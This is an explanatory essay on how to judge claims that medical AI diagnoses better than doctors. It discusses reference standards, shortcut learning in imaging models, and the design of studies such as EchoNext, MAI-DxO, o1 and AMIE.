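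Counting only biopsied patients gives the right answer here, since 30% of them have cancer in both groups. But doctors don't choose patients for biopsy at random. They might pick the ten patients who also had a lump and find cancer in six of them, which would make the AI look twice as good as the panel. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the share of positive results that prove correct is unbiased if only the test result determines who gets the reference test, but biased if other information about the patient also plays a part. An early correction by Begg and Greenes applies the disease rate among verified patients to everyone with the same test result, so it works in the first case but can fail in the second.

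Researchers often lack independent evidence even when they set out to settle disagreements. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviewed studies of tests for many gut infections at once. Only four of ten studies checked the results on which the new and standard tests disagreed, and their confirmatory tests were not independent enough of the tests in dispute.

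Outside evidence may also measure something other than the disease. *Why We Might Not Need to Stress About Ruling Out Inducible Myocardial Ischemia* (Bell, Semsarian and Doust, 2020) discusses a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. In a study of 1,896 patients, the test couldn't safely rule out poor blood supply to the heart, as judged mainly by experts reading scans. Yet death rates differed more between patients with high and low troponin than between patients with positive and negative scans. Bell and colleagues suggest that troponin may therefore be the better guide to prognosis. That doesn't make it better at detecting poor blood supply, since people with heart disease die for other reasons too. They also point out that a positive scan predicted later procedures to open the arteries, probably because the doctors who chose them had seen the scan results.

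### A network that learned from patients' pain

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade their arthritis as equally severe. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the radiologists' grades miss. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by using a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays.

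*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses this work as its case study because the researchers built the algorithm to remedy a health disparity, while most of the debate has been about algorithms that cause such disparities.

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied the knee images in the Hungarian student study. Pierson and colleagues trained the network on 25,049 observations of knees from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 from another 1,295. It was trained mainly to predict a pain score from 0 to 100, based on a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the knee. It also learned from radiologists' readings. During training it had to predict their Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, which helped it learn which features of a knee matter medically.

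The researchers then measured how much of the pain gap disappeared when they compared patients with the same severity, first using the radiologists' grades and then using the network's predictions:

| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
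| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did (confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8), but a gap of 6.1 points, more than half of the original, remained. Both measures also predicted individual pain poorly. The network accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grades accounted for 10%.

The difference could matter for treatment. Surgeons are more likely to replace a knee that has a higher severity grade. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that offered surgery to patients with severe pain and severe arthritis. When the rule used the network's measure of severity instead of the radiologists', the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative, since they couldn't observe how surgeons decide.

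### Is pain a fair umpire?

National Academies slides on the study give the central inference that if a network can predict pain from an image of the knee, then the pain is in the knee. The inference is good as long as the image contains information only about the knee. But an X-ray may also contain clues to a patient's weight, race or income, all of which are correlated with pain. A network that used these clues could explain part of the gap without detecting any disease.

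Pierson and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The network's score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and also after they adjusted for weight, age, recruitment site and other factors. I think the most convincing check would give the network no chance to learn a link between race and pain, and they came close to running it.

The researchers retrained the network without data from Black patients, and it still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average. They attribute the difference to the more diverse training data, though some of it could come from the networks recognizing race.

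Even if the signal is in the knee, using pain as the test favors the network, because it learned to predict pain while the radiologists graded visible damage on a scale that dates from the 1950s. Pierson and colleagues made the comparison fairer by converting each grade into the pain score that best matched it. The grades still allowed only five possible values, but the network kept its lead when they sorted its predictions into five groups too. The study therefore shows that the network extracts more information about pain from an X-ray than the grades contain, but not that it is better at diagnosing osteoarthritis, because people can have damaged knees without pain and painful knees without visible damage.

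Two results from later visits come closer to impartial evidence about disease. Among patients who started with equal pain, those whose network scores were worse by one standard deviation had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later. Among knees with the same initial grade, a worse network score also predicted a worse grade from radiologists later. Any bias in those later grades would favour the radiologists, so this is useful evidence that the network detected real disease early. But the effect was small, at 0.07 standard deviations.

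Response to treatment would be a stronger test. If surgery relieved pain in knees that the network rated severe and the radiologists rated mild, that would support the network's reading. The study had no such data. Outcome data of any kind are hard to get. Ziad Obermeyer, who co-wrote the study, said in a talk that acquiring the data for a project on heart recordings had taken several years (reported in Allegretto, 2023, *SIIM*).

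### Few rules for replacing a standard

There is little formal guidance on whether an AI should replace the expert panel if fair outside evidence shows that the AI performs better. White, Langendam and colleagues, in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, published in August 2026, screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that described how to establish a new reference standard. Seven were about methods, and six established a standard for a particular condition. Five of those six used a composite standard, which combines several tests. A composite can be a reasonable standard for future patients, but it is a poor way to judge between two tests if it includes one of them.

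The review proposes four steps: define what the standard is for, show that the current one is imperfect, compare the candidates, and decide whether a change would improve patients' care. It calls for formal guidance on each. A related 2025 review by White, Barker and colleagues, *Methods for developing diagnostic criteria for conditions without objective tests*, found no established guidance either on writing diagnostic criteria, which matter most for conditions that have no reference standard.

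Counting the extra cases that a new test finds is not enough to show whether using it would improve care. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* says that these cases are likely to differ from the ones existing tests detect. Doctors can rely on earlier treatment trials only if the new patients' risk is high enough to justify treatment and the treatment works as well for them. In the Dutch embolism study, most of the clots that only the software found were in the smallest branches of the lung arteries. Even if an umpire confirmed that all of those clots were real, doctors would still need to find out whether treating them helps patients.

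## Does reading what clinicians cannot see prove ability beyond theirs?

Some studies of AI don't need a panel or an adjudicator because a record outside the image gives the answer for every patient. The record might be a date of birth, a blood test, a genetic assay, or an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart). Because nobody decides the label by looking at the image, the mistakes of people who read such images don't limit the network's score.

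In Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), 26 ophthalmologists tried to tell men from women using photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and were right about 52% of the time. If labels of that quality had been the reference standard, a network that always identified sex correctly would have scored about 52%. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) instead scored a network on the same task against patients' records, and the network's AUC was 0.97.

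People often cite such results as evidence that AI can see more than doctors. To support a claim about diagnosis, a study has to show three things:

1. The image contains information about the condition.
2. The model reads that information better than clinicians who have tried the task, ideally after some training.
3. The model is responding to the disease, not to something that merely tends to accompany it.

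### Age, sex and blood pressure from the eye

Poplin and colleagues trained their networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The table shows results for 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy British volunteers:

| | Network | Guessing without the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Wrong by 3.3 years on average | 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | Wrong by 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg |
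| Body mass index | Wrong by 3.3 points | 3.6 points |
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 |

The AUC of 0.97 for sex means the network would pick out the man in 97% of random man-woman pairs, not that it classifies 97% of people correctly.

The retina clearly contains information about age and sex, although other groups have found it harder to extract. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) used photographs from a more varied group of hospital patients in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*. Their network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 and age with an error of 6.3 years. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that another network, by Korot and colleagues, fell from 86.5% to 78.6% accuracy for sex on photographs from a different source.

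The evidence on blood pressure is weaker because Poplin and colleagues compared the network's predictions only with guessing the average. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a network that can estimate age could beat that guess without detecting any effect of blood pressure on the eye.

They also trained a network to predict heart attacks and other major cardiac events over the next five years from photographs of the eye. Its AUC was 0.70. Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking together gave 0.72, as did SCORE, a standard risk calculator. Adding the network's prediction to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72. Only 105 people in the test had an event, so the study could have missed a small improvement. But the network seems to have recovered from the eye mostly what a doctor can learn by asking a few questions and measuring blood pressure.

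The researchers made heat maps of the image areas that most influenced each prediction. Three ophthalmologists recorded what each map highlighted without knowing which prediction it was for. They found blood vessels highlighted in 98% of the maps for systolic blood pressure and 95% of those for age, and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of those for sex. The maps for body mass index highlighted nothing specific. All the maps came from smaller networks that the researchers had trained separately, so the maps are indirect evidence about the networks in the table. Heat maps also can't identify what information a network used within the highlighted areas.

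Other evidence suggests that retinal age reflects something real about the body. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (2025) found that the gap between a person's predicted retinal age and their actual age was associated with death, dementia, cancer and later heart disease. The network's error is the useful result, because a patient's actual age is already known.

### What ophthalmologists learned in 15 minutes

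Delavari and colleagues asked what distinguishes men's retinas from women's, and whether doctors could learn to see it. They trained a network to tell them apart using a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They drew up 14 hypotheses about the differences from the network's heat maps and from artificial images that exaggerated what it associated with each sex.

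They tested these on 100 new photographs, and nine held up. Five of the nine held up again on another 400. Men had longer retinal blood vessels with more junctions and branches, vessels that covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

The 26 ophthalmologists then looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's retina and one woman's, and picked the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs were right 52.0% of the time. Neither result differed reliably from chance. Both groups then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. When the ophthalmologists repeated the test, their scores were 2.63 standard deviations higher, a very large effect.

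How often someone correctly picks the man from a random pair measures the same thing as the AUC, so we can compare people with networks. On the practice pairs, the ophthalmologists were right 74% of the time, about as good as the network that had supplied the hints. The comparison is loose because the photographs may have differed and the ophthalmologists were getting feedback as they went. They also scored far below the 0.97 of Poplin's network, which had learned from well over a million photographs. But in this case much of what clinicians "could not see" was something nobody had taught them to look for.

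### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black, White or Asian. On chest X-rays from three collections, the AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99. They stayed above 0.91 when the researchers trained a network on one collection and tested it on another. Networks also distinguished Black from White patients on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

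The researchers tested several possible explanations. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached 0.65. A network trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of 0.75, so disease may have helped somewhat, though a smaller training set could also lower the score.

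The researchers then degraded the chest X-rays. The last two rows of the table come from Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues' *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study.

| Change to the X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Brightest areas dimmed, to hide bone density | 0.94–0.96 |
| Random noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| One ninth of the image blanked out | 0.90–0.91 |
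| Only one ninth of the image kept | 0.60–0.88 |

Gichoya and colleagues filtered X-rays so heavily that the radiologists on their team couldn't tell the images were X-rays, yet neural networks could still recognize the patients' race from them. The researchers never identified the feature responsible.

This is strong evidence that the images contain the information, but weaker evidence that the networks have an ability radiologists lack, because the researchers did not ask radiologists to try the task. They relied on what they call "a widely held, but tacit, belief" that it is almost impossible. The belief is probably right about today's radiologists, but the ophthalmologists' progress is a reason to test it before concluding that people can't learn the task.

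Race is also not a disease, so recognizing it doesn't make a network better at diagnosis, and could make it worse. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to find disease on chest X-rays, kept the image features it had learned, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The disease network had therefore picked up information about race without being trained to, although this experiment doesn't show that it used that information in its diagnoses. The knee-pain researchers had to rule out a similar explanation for their network's results.

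### A fracture detector that didn't detect fractures

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset without being part of the disease. For example, if a hospital's emergency department has its own X-ray machine, patients scanned on that machine will have broken bones more often than the hospital's other patients. A network that can identify the machine from the image can predict fractures without detecting the fractures themselves.

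In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fractures, five facts about the patient, and 14 details of hospital procedure, such as the department and the scanner. The models predicted all 20 better than chance. They identified the scanner almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predicted whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC for fractures was 0.78, while a model that used the hospital details instead of the image reached 0.89.

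The researchers then took the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture and compared them with increasingly similar X-rays that didn't:

| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC for fractures |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital details | 0.52 |

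The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The fractures are still visible in the X-rays after patients are matched in this way, so a model that could detect fractures would still have ranked those X-rays higher. This model had apparently been relying on other factors that tend to accompany fractures.

The model was not strong. Its image features came from a network trained on everyday pictures, and the researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have erased the finer fractures. When they repeated the matching with a better detector, built by Gale and colleagues, its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer details to match on this time, but the result suggests that a network can learn to find fractures with good enough training.

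Shortcuts also occur in pneumonia detection. In *When the instrument is a machine*, the surgeon Rob Parisien summarizes a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. Pneumonia was about 30 times as common at one hospital as at another, so sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The networks could identify the hospital from 99.95% of the images.

An outside label does not prevent a model from scoring well by detecting which scanner was used. Even if a CT scan had confirmed every hip fracture, use of the emergency department's scanner would have predicted the fractures just as well, and the model's score would have looked even more trustworthy.

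Researchers can remove some shortcuts before training. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy* (2025) used 2,967 photographs, chosen so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, severity of eye disease and blood sugar, according to the Centre for Brain Health. But researchers can match patients only on recorded characteristics. Testing a model at distant hospitals helps detect shortcuts that matching misses, since a quirk of one hospital's equipment is unlikely to recur elsewhere. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) describes a network that detects an inherited thickening of the heart muscle from the heart's electrical signals. The network had an AUC of 0.96 in the original study and 0.92 on patients from Bern, Oxford and Seoul.

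### EchoNext and the 13 cardiologists

Predicting age or race has little to do with a doctor's job. EchoNext is a better test of superiority because it looks for disease, and cardiologists attempted the same task. It analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. An ECG is cheap and routine, but doctors normally need an echocardiogram to diagnose structural heart disease, such as a leaking valve or a weakened heart muscle.

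Developers at Columbia University and the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system trained EchoNext to predict echocardiogram results from ECGs, and published the work in *Nature* in 2025. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026) reports that they used more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from over 230,000 patients, and that the AUC at their own hospitals was 0.85. An ECG therefore contains a good deal of information about the heart's structure.

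Thirteen cardiologists then tried to spot structural heart disease in 3,200 ECGs. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* gives the scores as 77% for EchoNext and 64% for the cardiologists. When the cardiologists could see EchoNext's risk score, their accuracy rose to 69%, as Medical Dialogues reported in *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*. They would have done better still by accepting its answer every time. (News reports disagree about whether the 77% is overall accuracy or the share of diseased hearts that EchoNext found. If it is the latter, we would also need to know how many false alarms it raised.)

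These are overall figures for the group, so they show that EchoNext beat the typical cardiologist, but not whether it beat the best of the 13 or their majority vote. ICNS, a Spanish research institute, points out that the cardiologists also had no medical history or physical examination to go on. The comparison is therefore a fair test of reading ECGs, though it does not closely resemble a consultation.

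EchoNext also had an advantage in training. It had learned from an enormous number of ECGs paired with echocardiogram results, while cardiologists seldom get such systematic feedback. A stronger comparison would first let the cardiologists study several hundred such pairs. They might not catch up, but the remaining gap would be a much better measure of what people can't see.

Human judgment also enters the labels indirectly, because they came from reports that relied on clinicians' interpretation (AJMC, 2025). Random mistakes in those reports would tend to shrink EchoNext's measured lead. If the reports were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent of everyone's ECG readings, the formula for apparent accuracy would put EchoNext's true accuracy at 80% and the cardiologists' at about 66%, a slightly wider gap than the measured one. Systematic errors are more troublesome because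 they could inflate the lead. If these hospitals' echocardiogram readers consistently overdiagnose some condition, EchoNext could have learned to do the same, while the cardiologists reading ECGs would have had no opportunity to learn that pattern.

### Did EchoNext find real disease?

The developers also ran EchoNext on ECGs from about 85,000 patients without telling their doctors the results. Physics World reported that EchoNext rated 9% of them as high risk. Of these, 55% later had their first echocardiogram, and almost three-quarters of those scans found disease, twice the usual rate for a first scan.

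That is roughly 3,100 positive scans out of 4,200. But the doctors chose whom to scan, presumably picking patients they already suspected had a problem, so the rate may have been lower among the roughly 3,400 high-risk patients who had no scan. A small pilot study addressed this by following people EchoNext had flagged, and Medical Dialogues reported that 73% of the high-risk participants had structural heart disease that nobody had recognized.

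These results make it unlikely that EchoNext was merely recognizing a machine or a hospital department, but they don't rule out other shortcuts. Structural heart disease is more common in old age, so part of EchoNext's success could come from ECG patterns that indicate age. Researchers could check this with the test Badgeley and colleagues used, comparing patients of similar age, sex and medical history to see how much the AUC falls. Such a shortcut would matter less for screening than for a claim of superior diagnosis, since a hospital mainly wants to know whom to scan.

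The developers also present EchoNext as a screening tool. Pathway Labs, the company that sells it, describes it as a way to decide who needs an echocardiogram, not as a standalone diagnostic test. In June 2026, Shryock reported in *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG* that the FDA had cleared EchoNext for six indications, including heart failure and valve disease. Pathway Labs says that studies have covered more than 500,000 patients at over 20 hospitals. The company has a commercial interest in the results, as does Columbia, which according to NewYork-Presbyterian has applied for a patent.

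The same month, *Nature Medicine* published the case of a man who had gone to an emergency department with breathlessness and left with a diagnosis of asthma. EchoNext later flagged his ECG, an echocardiogram revealed a weakened heart, and he eventually had a successful transplant. One case can't show how often this happens. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a 2026 review of similar software, found that randomized trials had shown earlier detection but no reduction in deaths or in hospital stays for heart failure.

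### Does this make superiority at ordinary diagnosis more likely?

These studies support the fairly narrow claim that a network can outperform experts at a task experts don't normally perform. It is harder to say whether that should change our minds about pneumonia or diabetic eye disease, which experts diagnose every day.

Reading what clinicians cannot see may prove ability beyond theirs, partly because the results refute the common assumption that specialists would already have noticed anything important in an image. Without that assumption, it is less natural to treat every disagreement between a network and a panel as the network's mistake. Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, told Knowable Magazine how hard it is to know whether the software has flagged a real abnormality that he is missing.

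Poplin's study adds some support to this argument. The team trained its networks on the same type of photograph, and by the same procedure, that Gulshan and colleagues had used for diabetic retinopathy. The retinopathy network had learned from ophthalmologists' grades and could only be scored against them. With labels from patients' records, much the same method produced networks that could do things no ophthalmologist could. It is therefore at least plausible that the grades limited performance in the earlier study more than the network did.

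The hip fracture study is the best evidence on the other side. Its image features identified the scanner almost perfectly, which no radiologist would expect to do by eye, but the same features were useless for finding fractures once the patients were properly matched. A model can evidently do something experts cannot and still be incompetent at their ordinary work, so it would be a mistake to infer much about one ability from the other.

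Experts are also likely to perform worst on unfamiliar tasks. Ophthalmologists had no reason to learn the difference between men's and women's retinas, and they improved greatly in 15 minutes. They have spent years learning to recognize diabetic retinopathy, so a network has less room to improve on them. Even a network that is better on average may miss things they see. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the example of software that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. He expects the radiologists would still catch some of the 5% it missed.

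The results from eyes and X-rays should make us only slightly more confident that AI can beat a panel at ordinary diagnosis, because we would expect them even if networks were worse than radiologists at finding pneumonia. EchoNext should count for more, because it detects a disease that cardiologists treat, and cardiologists tried the same task. The closest equivalent for pneumonia would be to train a network on X-rays labelled from CT scans and laboratory tests, then compare it with radiologists who had practised on the same labels.

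## How well do published claims of superhuman diagnosis stand up?

Readers can check any claim that AI diagnoses better than doctors by asking four questions. Where did the correct diagnosis come from? Who decided whether an answer matched it? Which doctors did the researchers compare with the AI, and under what conditions? Did the AI beat the average doctor, the best doctor, or a group of doctors working together? The best-known recent studies do fairly well on the first question, because the doctors being tested did not set the correct answers, but less well on the last two.

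### Imaging studies up to 2020

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that compared deep learning with experts at reading medical images. It excluded studies in which the human readers had also set the correct answers. This overlap favoured the ophthalmologists in Gulshan and colleagues' work on diabetic eye disease.

The remaining evidence was still weak. HealthDay (2020) lists ten records of randomized trials, only two of them published, and 81 non-randomized studies. Nine of the 81 were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the comparison before collecting the data, and six took place in real clinical settings. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the 81 to be at high risk of bias. Even so, researchers reported in 61 of the abstracts that the AI was at least as good as the clinicians.

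The typical study compared the AI with only four experts. If radiologists' accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the average of four is uncertain by about five points either way. Many small leads over radiologists may therefore reflect who happened to take part. The exclusion rule also allowed labels set by a second panel, so the scoring ceiling could still apply.

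### When the answer is a written diagnosis

Studies of language models often use case conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each conference, a specialist reasons through a difficult case, and the hospital then reveals the diagnosis, usually confirmed by a tissue sample or another decisive test. The doctors who later attempt the case in a study had no part in establishing that diagnosis.

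Marking the answers still requires expert judgment. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus". Both describe an infection of the heart's lining, but the second also names the bacterium. A grader has to decide whether the first is close enough to the second to count as correct.

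This is much easier than making the diagnosis. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can usually tell whether two phrases refer to it. Graders still make mistakes, and their effect is simple to work out. Let a be the share of cases a doctor or AI truly gets right, s the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and l the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right. Then:

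score = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)l

A grader may reject a fraction s of correct diagnoses and accept a fraction l of incorrect ones. If these rates are the same for the AI and the doctors, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (1 − s − l), so grading errors normally shrink a lead. Greater leniency towards one side can create a lead, though, and a larger lead would take more leniency.

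### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Nori and colleagues turned 304 of the journal's cases into an interactive test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and releases only what the doctor or AI requests. MAI-DxO is a procedure in which one language model plays five doctors: one keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the others' work.

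*Science* published the study in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) adds that there were 325 emergency patients, and that physicians who couldn't look anything up were right on 22% of the journal cases.

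#### Who marked the answers

In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's model o3 marked the answers on a five-point scale written by physicians. A score of four or five, meaning that the patient's care would be largely unchanged, counted as correct. Microsoft's own physicians independently graded 56 of the AI's answers and 56 of the doctors'. Their agreement with o3, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on the AI's answers and 0.87 on the doctors'. They disagreed with o3 on five of the 112 answers, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

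MAI-DxO's lead is too large to be explained by the fact that o3 marked the answers of a version it also powered. If MAI-DxO were really no better than the physicians with reference materials, who were right on 36% of cases, o3 would have had to accept almost three-quarters of its wrong answers to give it 83%, while marking the physicians correctly. The judge would then have disagreed with Microsoft's physicians far more than five times in 112, unless they were just as lenient towards the AI.

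#### A simulation built around the published diagnosis

Doctors and AI often ask for tests that the original patient never had. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this revealed that the request departed from the original workup, so the researchers had it invent plausible results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

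If a published diagnosis is wrong, though, the invented results will tend to support it, so the test can't show that MAI-DxO is better than the hospital team that published the case. This limitation matters little when a tissue sample settled the diagnosis, but it could matter more for emergency patients if the final diagnosis in the record is only the treating doctors' conclusion.

#### The doctors it beat

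The 2025 version tested 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and diagnosed 20% of cases correctly. The best physician reached 41%, well below MAI-DxO. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the researchers had denied the physicians textbooks, colleagues and other ordinary resources, and that 21 people were too few for broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues had banned searching partly because the published cases are online.

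The *Science* study addresses part of this criticism. Reference materials raised the physicians' accuracy by 14 points, closing just under a quarter of the 61-point gap. The physicians still worked alone, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists might refer patients this difficult to specialists. So much of the remaining 47-point lead on the journal cases may come from testing generalists on specialists' cases. The 33-point lead on emergency cases is better evidence about everyday medicine.

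Extra testing doesn't explain MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians. According to DoNews, its estimated cost was $5,430 per journal case, compared with $4,725 for the physicians with reference materials. But a version with a spending limit was still right 80.9% of the time, at $2,241 per case.

The five simulated doctors don't explain much of the gap either, since GPT-5 scored 78.9% without them. They do make the comparison look odd, because the study compared a simulated panel with individual doctors. The researchers could have compared it with a group of doctors without collecting more data. In the 2025 version, the 21 physicians gave 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, or about 14 per case. Unless the physicians tended to make the same mistakes, their most common answer could be right much more often than 20% of the time.

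The journal cases also included only patients with serious or unusual diseases, so a system that diagnosed rare diseases in healthy people would not have scored any lower.

### OpenAI's o1 and the word "superhuman"

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on several sets of written cases and concluded that it was superhuman in every experiment. The table shows five of the tasks. "Doctors" means senior doctors for the teaching cases, and doctors using conventional resources such as internet searches for the last two rows.

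| Task | Cases | How graders scored the answers | Graders' kappa | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses | 143 | Against the published diagnosis | 0.66 | 78% included it | Not compared |
| Choose the next test | 132 | Against what the hospital did | 0.28 | 87.5% correct | Not compared |
| Explain the reasoning | 20, in four stages | On a 10-point scale for written reasoning | 0.89 | 78 of 80 perfect | 28 of 80 perfect |
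| Decide on management | 5 | With a marking guide written by experts | 0.71 | 86% | 34% |
| Diagnose older test cases | 6 | By points for each response | 0.42 | 97% | 74% |

Two physicians graded the model's answers for each task. They agreed on 86% of the test choices, and nearly all the choices were good, so the low kappa of 0.28 is less worrying than it looks.

o1-preview's results don't support the claim that it was "superhuman in every experiment". On the six older cases, it scored an estimated 20 points higher than doctors, but the confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 41, so chance could explain the difference. It did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. It mostly did about as well as the older GPT-4 at estimating the probability of disease before and after a test.

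The doctors' scores also came from earlier studies, so the graders did not mark human and AI answers mixed together. They could have been slightly more generous or harsher than the earlier graders.

The management cases depend most on expert opinion. Whether a patient has endocarditis is a matter of fact, but the "right" next step was whatever the experts' marking guide rewarded. o1-preview would have gained no marks for suggesting something better than the experts had thought of. It could also have gained marks by listing many reasonable steps, where a busy doctor would write down only the important ones. The gap on these cases was 55 points in the published version, and allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that it can't be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority.

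#### Second opinions in an emergency department

The best experiment used 79 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. The full o1 model and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points during each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

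| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

Brodeur and colleagues checked the blinding by asking the two graders to guess whether each list came from a person or an AI. Both said they couldn't tell for about 84% of the lists. One grader guessed on 16.5% of the lists and seems to have been right on 14.8% of all lists, or about nine in ten of their guesses. The other guessed nearly as often and was usually wrong. So the blinding mostly worked, but one grader may sometimes have recognized the AI's style.

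The lead is also much smaller than MAI-DxO's. In the published version, which epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes, o1 scored 67.1% on arrival across 76 patients, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. It correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better physician on arrival, and three more at admission. Chance could explain a difference of that size. If o1 had been no better than the first physician, the graders could have produced its arrival lead by accepting only about a quarter of its wrong lists. The blinding makes this unlikely, but the margin for error is much smaller than in the Microsoft study.

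The comparison shows that o1 did at least as well as two individual physicians. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, praised the paper in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* but criticized the press release for saying that o1 had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to offer a second opinion from written records, without treating anyone. Other clinicians had already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to record.

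*Science* published the study in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The title no longer included the word "superhuman".

Another study from the same month was less favorable about lists of possible diagnoses. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found language models highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but weaker at producing the list. The results may conflict partly because of how lists are marked. A list can earn full marks for containing the right disease even if it leaves out other conditions that a doctor would need to rule out.

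### Google's AMIE

McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested Google's system for medical conversations, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), on the same journal's case conferences. As Nori and colleagues point out, AMIE received each case as a finished summary, so it didn't have to decide what to ask before listing ten possible diagnoses. Its list included the right diagnosis in 59% of cases, compared with 34% for clinicians working unaided and 44% for clinicians who could use search engines and other standard resources. As with MAI-DxO, access to ordinary resources narrowed the gap.

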